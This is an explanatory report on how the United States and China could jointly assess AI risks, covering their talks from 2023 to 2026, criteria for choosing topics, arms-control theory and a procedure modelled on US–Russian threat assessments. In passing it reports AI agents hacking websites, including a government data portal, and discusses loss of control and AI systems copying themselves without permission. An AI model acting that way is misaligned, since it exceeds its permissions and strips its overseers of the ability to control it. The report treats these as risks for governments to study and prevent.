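# Joint assessment of AI risks by the United States and China: what it could involve and whether such cooperation has worked before

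## What joint risk assessment means and where US–China talks on AI stand

In a joint risk assessment, two or more governments, or experts they trust, examine the same danger and record where they agree and differ on its likelihood, severity and causes. Rivals can do this while they continue to compete. The most important rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) are the United States and China, which lead the field. Their presidents agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for incidents. The dialogue has begun as part of wider trade talks, but the channel was still in preparation in November.

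A joint assessment can be useful even if the two sides reach different conclusions. Suppose American experts think a certain model could help an amateur produce a pathogen, and Chinese experts doubt it. If the two groups write down why they disagree (perhaps they ran different tests or assumed different levels of laboratory skill), each government learns what evidence would change the other's mind. It also gets a better idea of how the other would react in an emergency.

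### How it differs from intelligence sharing, arms control and common regulation

In a joint assessment of AI risks, the two governments reach a judgement together, and much of the evidence they use can be public, such as published research and reports of past incidents. In intelligence sharing, one government hands over information, often gathered in secret, and the other draws its own conclusions. Arms control goes further than joint assessment because it limits what each side may build or use and requires a way to check compliance. Common regulation would put the same duties on companies in both countries. A joint assessment imposes no such limits or duties, so a government that would refuse a treaty might still take part.

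The Washington think tank Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended keeping these activities apart in practice as well. It proposed starting with two topics from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, "a shared understanding of risk" and best practices for reducing it, and limiting both at first to narrow risks that experts can treat as technical problems. Limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Talks on regulation or on export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, would run separately. Both governments would have to want this separation, and in 2024 they did not.

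Officials tend to use "cooperation" for all of this. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides the term into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", and collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent on the design and use of AI but undertook no joint effort. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that tested AI models at the time. The paper notes that scholars disagree on what these words mean.

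The distinction matters because it affects how much a rival gets to see. Governments can coordinate by comparing results while keeping their models, tests and staff at home, but to collaborate they usually have to give the other side's people access to some of these. Nearly everything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023 is coordination. A working incident channel would be a small form of collaboration, because one government cannot run it alone.

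### The dangers under discussion

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. The two governments' interests overlap most clearly on this risk, since such a group could attack either country.

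Accidents and loss of control have no human attacker. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Smaller accidents have already happened. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

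The remaining danger is that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. An AI agent run by an American company might, for example, break into the network of a Chinese power utility. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion that came from the United States and resembled the work of state hackers. The company may not have noticed yet, and then American officials would not know about the intrusion and could not explain it. The Chinese government would still have to decide how to respond. In an article of 15 November 2026 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. Much of the harm would come from the response, which a quick and credible message could prevent even between governments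 that agree on little else.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Official talks on AI stem from an agreement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made on 15 November 2023, when they met in Woodside, California. The notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), was two sentences long and did not include an agenda. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI.

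The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The choice of leaders reflected different aims for the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, describes the Chinese side as treating the dialogue mainly as a way to support the overall relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

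Both governments called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). Four attendees described a less friendly meeting to the Los Angeles Times. They said the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks, above all AI that escapes human control. The Chinese officials dismissed the topic as academic and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back.

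Former American officials disagree about why. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials saw American talk of misalignment and loss of control as rather abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI across its economy. He added that they tend to suspect a trap when the United States proposes restricting any capability. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was either uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its risks. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely.

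If Sullivan is right, a joint assessment could have changed minds in Geneva by producing better evidence that both sides shared. It would have made little difference if the Chinese officials understood the danger and set it aside for bargaining reasons. Both men in this disagreement served in the Biden administration, so their accounts cannot establish what the Chinese delegation thought.

One result followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some accounts of this statement overstate it. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, described an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons altogether. The Asia Society's narrower wording covers only the decision to use them, which would leave room for AI in early warning or communications. Before the renewed dialogue in 2026, the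 Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. According to the Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it continued after the change of administration.

### The revival in May 2026

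According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases and the systems of banks and hospitals. Its debut alarmed both governments, and officials began quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May.

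On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the visit had produced an agreement between the two presidents to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no agenda. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Wire China noted American press reports of a wider agenda for the summit, covering unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools, but neither government had confirmed it.

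aisafetychina collected the views of Chinese experts outside government on what forms of cooperation they would accept. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow work, including technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises on AI-related scenarios, and talks on terminology and risk frameworks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reporting and on methods of evaluating models, but warned that China would not accept being brought into risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her condition rules out having American experts write the assessment and Chinese experts only comment on it.

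Chinese specialists also seemed to take loss of control more seriously than the delegation in Geneva had. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other fields, and cited Mythos as a sign of how fast capabilities were advancing. These experts do not speak for the government, but their views help shape the domestic debate, as aisafetychina points out.

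The two countries' trade negotiators also now did most of the coordinating on AI, according to Fudan University researchers citing Reuters. The researchers saw a practical reason for this, as the trade teams met often and had a stable channel. They also expected the dialogue to lean towards trade-related questions, including export controls. This arrangement is close to the opposite of what Brookings recommended, and it puts AI in the same negotiations as export controls, the subject that took over the Geneva meeting.

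Bessent's timetable slipped. The eight weeks from the summit ended in early July, but on 3 September Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

### What the two governments put in writing in September 2026

The gap ended on 19–20 September, 28 months after Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States. A few days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called these talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The new series has therefore held at least one official session, but it took place within a trade negotiation, and neither government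 has published an assessment from it.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House released its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side, and they match almost word for word. Both lists include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

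The American and Chinese texts differ only slightly. The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, which does not imply greater-than-human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council said "in November 2026".

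Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel and what each side would tell the other. An agreement to exchange views also falls short of joint assessment. Two delegations can each read out a list of concerns and do nothing more, which would barely count as coordination in the terms of Bucknall and colleagues. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

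Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and that it would keep talking to Washington as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China also has an official dialogue on AI with the United Kingdom.

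### What officials have said since

In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each side would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This was an American expectation that went beyond the September texts, which contain nothing about testing. Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

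Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. According to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. Chinese officials had dismissed much the same concern in Geneva. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

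American officials claimed more than this. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments held to it, this understanding would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, so for now it rests on the account of Bessent, who took part in the talks. Nobody has defined a "major" military action or what counts as involvement, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording.

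The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails turn out to be voluntary or purely bilateral, but he has not said that they will be.

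### The dialogue, the channel and the Miami summit

In November the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins") that the two sides had confirmed a further session for 27 November. It also reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had co-chaired the September session, and that the two sides were again preparing through the trade mechanism. UDN did not name the officials who had confirmed the date, and its report came out before the 27th, so it cannot confirm whether the delegations met.

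The channel is further behind. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times, previewing the Shenzhen meeting, expected the leaders only to bring the idea closer to completion. In their reported remarks of 20 November, neither Trump nor Bessent announced that the channel had opened. It appears to exist as a written commitment but not to operate yet.

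The leaders' next chance to meet was the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend on 14–15 December, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had already cited sources in July who said that Washington was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents. AsiaOne expected the Miami meeting to deal with trade, namely the final tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce. Its report mentioned no AI agreement planned for the meeting.

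## Choosing which AI risks to assess together

The dialogue that the two presidents agreed on in September covers the "risks and benefits" of AI, which could include almost any AI topic. Officials have to settle on a scope before their experts can assess anything. Otherwise, each side will raise whatever suits it, as the delegations did in Geneva. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, advised in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the two governments should start with the subjects where progress is most likely, perhaps through a working group on one or two of them.

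### Three tests for a subject

A subject is suitable if both governments expect the danger to harm them, neither can manage it alone, and their experts can discuss it without revealing much that the other side could exploit. If only one government expects harm, it will probably have to offer a concession on another issue to get the other's help. If each can protect itself, neither has much reason to accept the political drawbacks of meeting. If a useful discussion would give away secrets, the governments will order their experts to say very little.

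AI help with biological or chemical weapons comes closest to passing all three tests. An epidemic that a terrorist group started in one country could soon reach the other, whichever country's model the group had used. Neither government can cut off this help alone, because a group that gets no help from an American model can turn to a Chinese one. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, call this "safety arbitrage". Experts can also use published science to discuss much of the danger, such as where most amateurs fail in making a pathogen and what sort of advice would help them succeed. They could not safely exchange the exact questions that a model answered well, because such a list would help terrorists and show the other side where the model's safeguards fail.

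Cyberattacks by non-state groups also harm both countries, but experts will find them harder to discuss. The methods a criminal gang uses to break into a hospital network also work for an intelligence service, so a government that fully described the threat would reveal something about its own abilities. Each side also suspects the other. In his television interview of 20 November, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence, AsiaOne reported. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by assessing only criminal and terrorist groups, and only weaknesses in software that both countries use.

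Losing control of an AI system would threaten both countries if the system could copy itself or act across borders. A government that supervised its own developers perfectly would still depend on how well the other government supervised its developers. Much of the research on this risk is public, but some of the best evidence comes from misbehaviour in unreleased models. Companies keep that evidence private because it also reveals what the models can do.

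It is less certain that both governments expect this harm, though Chinese officials have become more willing to speak of it. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 23 October that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The phrase "under human control" could also describe a state's ordinary supervision of its technology companies, so the experts would first have to agree on which failures they meant.

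AI in nuclear command is an unusual case because both countries would suffer terribly from an accidental launch, but the details of their command systems are among their best-kept secrets. Neither can make sure that the other keeps people in charge of its weapons. The Lima statement affirmed a principle without requiring either side to disclose anything. Brookings points out that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to go further, with detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risk and limits that both sides accept. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. His proposal would be much harder to carry out than the Lima statement, because experts cannot assess a real command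 system without knowing how it works, though they could work with an invented one.

Military AI in general is the least suitable of the five subjects, since each side hopes to gain from it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Chan thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits on its military capabilities at this stage. The understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen has done little to change this because, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

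The question of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war might still be suitable for joint assessment. Liao said that concrete scenarios of this kind are lacking. American and Chinese experts could write them together using fictional forces, so that neither country would have to describe its own. Even supporters of formal limits see a use for such talks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours negotiated rules on autonomous weapons but recommends caution and continued conversation if arms control is too risky for now.

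### What openness can cost

Political scientists have studied the danger of revealing too much mainly in arms control. Two rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome an arms race would produce, without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but that states refuse because the inspectors would see other things too. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or to build up its own forces.

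They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together, compared with what they would have if the deal broke down. G is what the cheating state gains by ending up armed instead of caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the states give to the next round. The left-hand side is the most the cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance of discovery, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

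Inspections raise τ and so make cheating less attractive. They also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict, and beyond some point that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal needs a level of openness high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, and sometimes no such level exists. If inspections exposed nothing of military value, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

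How much a country risks by admitting inspectors depends on which other secrets are close to what they want to see. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. It feared that the United States would use the visits to help overthrow him, and American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

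The American and Soviet governments dealt with this problem in the 1980s by agreeing to narrower inspections. The United States had proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Under the later treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans planned to use a sensor at one production site to detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

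A joint assessment of AI risks doesn't verify limits, so neither government has to prove that it is complying, and no minimum level of openness is necessary. Each government can decide subject by subject what to disclose and can stop when it likes. But Coe and Vaynman observe that even voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the reporting state meant to keep secret. For example, if Chinese experts described in detail how one of their models finds flaws in software, American officials would learn something about China's ability to attack networks.

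Joint assessment still requires some openness, because it is of little use if either side suspects that the other has reported only its harmless results. The two sides can reduce this suspicion by relying on evidence that each can check for itself, such as published research and tests of open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. A third party could similarly combine confidential findings on AI, if both governments trusted it to be impartial and keep secrets.

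The Iraqi case is also relevant to deciding what a joint assessment should cover. If the two governments agree in advance which subjects are off limits, an expert who declines to discuss one of them will seem less like he is hiding something.

### Illustration: when sharing pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hazard has a 5% chance each year of costing a state $200 billion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If sharing information with a rival cuts the chance to 4%, the expected loss falls by $2 billion, to $8 billion. Sharing is worthwhile if what the rival learns costs the state $1 billion in the same year, but not if it costs $5 billion.

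The result depends on how long the effects last. If the state bears the $5 billion cost only once and the lower risk continues, it recovers the cost by the middle of the third year. If the rival can use the information every year, the state loses a net $3 billion annually. Each government must make its own calculation, and the exchange will take place only if both expect to gain.

No official could estimate these numbers confidently for a real danger, but officials can more easily judge which way of sharing information exposes less. Two governments that discuss types of biological misuse may get much of the benefit of exchanging full test results while exposing far less.

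### Whether the two countries see the same risks

The most systematic evidence on this comes from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compares 44 policy documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they concerned. Two authors then separately judged how closely the two countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

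They called overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement alongside important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. This is how they classified the main topics:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
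| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The overlap was therefore strongest on ordinary product quality. The dangers most likely to bring two rival governments together come under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement was only moderate and varied widely. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but American ones did so more often. A Chinese standards committee included such weapons in an AI safety standard in 2024 and dropped them from a later draft. One state-linked Chinese institute tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but it treated this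 as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet.

So an American and a Chinese expert could both report that a model had "failed" a chemical weapons test and mean different things. The Chinese expert might mean that the model produced a prohibited sentence, while the American might mean that it gave an amateur real help.

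On cyber risks, Siddiqui and colleagues found concern in both sides' documents about AI that writes malicious software and about the theft of model weights. They found more concern in American documents about accidentally strengthening a rival's cyber capabilities. They also found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but Americans discussed this far more widely. The weak overlap on risk assessments relates to domestic policy, not diplomacy, but it suggests that the two delegations may arrive with different ideas of what an assessment should contain.

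The comparison has aged because it predates Mythos and its American half depends heavily on an executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while almost half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The comparison also lacks a formal measure of how consistently different readers sorted the passages. The paper warns that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

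Kimmel tried to measure that worth directly in a small survey before the September summit. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people involved in AI safety or in Track 2 talks (unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other private individuals). They gave each of twelve possible subjects two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how likely a government dialogue was to make meaningful progress on it and one for how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

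Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these subjects was valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about achieving it. They gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-ranked subjects were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

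Kimmel's survey covered only thirteen people, drawn from his professional contacts and their referrals, so it cannot establish what American experts think, still less what Chinese officials would accept. Kimmel also took some of the twelve topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the survey is not a fully independent check on their work. The former officials' doubts still deserve attention because they were the respondents who had negotiated with China.

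Chinese experts outside government give a somewhat different list. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and limits on AI in nuclear command. Her list, as the newsletter reports it, doesn't include biological weapons, which were prominent in Kimmel's results, although Xiao Qian mentioned biosecurity. Sun would include loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes and AI's effects on employment. Cai also warned that security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, a description many Chinese readers would apply to American export controls.

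American officials now put most weight on non-state actors and on China itself. Kimmel writes that some policymakers see China as the main AI safety risk. Even the two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differed in scope. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account, which dealt with military decisions, with the Chinese one, which dealt with AI as a whole. The evidence suggests that the two countries worry about many of the same things but rank and define them differently. A joint assessment could begin with those definitions.

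### A technical agenda, red lines or pacing

Even if the two governments agree on the subjects, they may disagree about what the talks are for. Brookings wants specialists to exchange findings without negotiating, beginning with AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with unreliable systems that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. It borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Under this approach, each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and asks for nothing in return. Brookings would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

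Others want the talks to restrain the two countries. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by Brookings, suggested that the governments could define red lines, uses of AI that neither would tolerate. His list covers cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by third parties. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The most ambitious proposals would control the pace of AI development. Kimmel cites Plan A, a scenario that includes agreements to declare computing power and to pause AI training by 2029. He considers it unrealistic because China may see such a deal as a hidden way to contain its rise.

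Supporters of red lines can object that, under the technical approach, experts may meet for years without changing what anyone does. Kimmel accepts that both governments could have reasons to talk and do nothing. They might want another item for a summit statement, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. If dangerous capabilities arrive before the two sides have built much trust, a slow exchange of methods will not have prepared them.

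But red lines and pauses require verification, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again. A ban on certain AI-enabled cyber operations would mean little unless each side could inspect the other's intelligence services. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general but makes an exception for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states might find superintelligence easier to control because its development would probably look different from most civilian work and no economy yet depends on it. This is doubtful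 if superintelligence is developed from the same general-purpose models that companies already sell, because inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from a commercial one.

Politics also favours the narrower agenda for now. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. China's stated position is less restrictive. Wang has called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but he did not say what these would require of Chinese developers. Both camps, including McGuire, who supports tighter export controls, want to keep those controls out of the safety dialogue.

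The experts could examine possible red lines without asking their governments to adopt any. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend something similar, an official dialogue to seek initial agreement on which dangers developers must test for and which thresholds are critical. Suppose the proposed red line is that no AI system may copy itself to another computer without permission. The experts would record what counts as copying and as permission, what evidence would show a violation, and how likely they think one is. Each government would then know whether the other understood the terms in the same way.

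## Writing a threat assessment together

American and Russian experts wrote joint assessments of Iran's missiles in 2009 and of nuclear terrorism in 2011. Officials of the two countries also compared their secret estimates of Iranian and North Korean missiles in 2009. Their experience suggests a procedure that American and Chinese experts could follow once their governments have chosen a subject.

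### The procedure step by step

The two teams need comparable members. Brookings blames part of the trouble at the Geneva talks on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, and recommends that each side send both. Each team needs experts to write the technical estimate and officials who know what their government will let them disclose.

The teams start by agreeing on written definitions of terms such as "agent" and "unauthorised access", and can borrow from the glossaries that unofficial talks have produced. They then agree on a question and a time horizon, such as "How likely is an AI agent to interrupt a hospital's services in the other country during 2027?" This is specific enough to answer jointly, while "Are AI agents dangerous?" is too loose. At the end of 2027, the teams can check whose estimate was closer.

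A large question is easier to assess if the teams divide it into stages. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision, and looking for the risk at each step. An intrusion by an AI agent also has stages, because the agent has to leave the environment its developer set up, get into a foreign network and do damage there before anyone stops it. Two teams might agree about the early stages and disagree only about the last.

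Each team next writes its own assessment without seeing the other's. If they worked from a common draft, the side that wrote it would set the framing, and the other could only amend the draft. Chinese experts have already objected to a similar arrangement. The teams should also exchange assessments on the same day, so that neither can write its own as a reply to the other's.

After the exchange they mark each difference as one of fact, inference or value. The American and Russian officials who met in December 2009 had differences of all three kinds. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment Talks* (2010), a secret cable that later leaked, records them in detail:

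- **Fact.** The Americans believed that Iran built the body of its Shahab-3 missile from aluminium, which would give it a longer range than steel. The Russians asked whether this was speculation. The Americans replied that Iran had been trying to buy aluminium alloys. Better evidence could settle a question like this.
- **Inference.** Both sides knew that Iran had tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 2,000 km. The Russians expected Iran to deploy it in five or six years. The Americans said they would not be surprised to see a limited number within one year, because Iran did not test its missiles as thoroughly as the United States or Russia did before fielding them.
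- **Value.** The Russians thought that a missile with a fixed launch pad and poor accuracy was pointless as a weapon. They reserved the word "threat" for missiles that a country could produce in quantity and intended to use against Russia or the United States. The Americans were willing to worry about less. No further intelligence about Iran would have settled this.

Once the teams have sorted their differences, they can look for more evidence on differences of fact and state their assumptions on differences of inference. Political leaders have to deal with differences of value. Officials within a single government can also disagree over inference. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the American intelligence agencies' conclusion that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and said he thought it was very close to having one. Just Security, a journal of law and policy, argued that the real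 dispute was over how to interpret the facts.

Finally, the governments decide whether to publish the assessment. Outside experts can find mistakes in a published assessment, but there are weaknesses the teams would discuss only in confidence. The governments can also publish a paper and keep an annex confidential, or brief officials privately before the paper comes out.

### Three formats

The governments could exchange national papers, ask a group of experts from both countries to write one paper, or rely on an international panel.

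| Format | Speed | Candour | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged national papers | Months per round, since officials can start from estimates they already have | High if the talks are confidential, but each side chooses what to hand over | Each paper carries a government's weight, but there may be no shared conclusion |
| Joint expert paper | About a year | Experts can depart from official positions, but either side can block a sentence | Depends on the experts' reputation and their access to officials |
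| International panel | A year or more per edition | Mostly limited to published research | Broad scientific backing, but no government has to respond |

The official talks of 2009 followed the first format. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed to them in July, the Americans presented their analyses in September, and the Russians presented theirs on 22 December. The officials discussed warhead weights and deployment dates that neither government would have published. They were still careful, and the Russians did not hand over paper copies of their presentations. Vladimir Nazarov, who led the Russian team, hoped the talks might eventually lead to a joint document.

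The United States and China would probably do best to begin by exchanging papers, because they already have an official dialogue and would not have to agree on a text. Meanwhile, an unofficial group could write a joint paper on the same question. If the group found common ground that the officials had missed, the officials could adopt it without negotiating it.

### Iran's missiles, 2009

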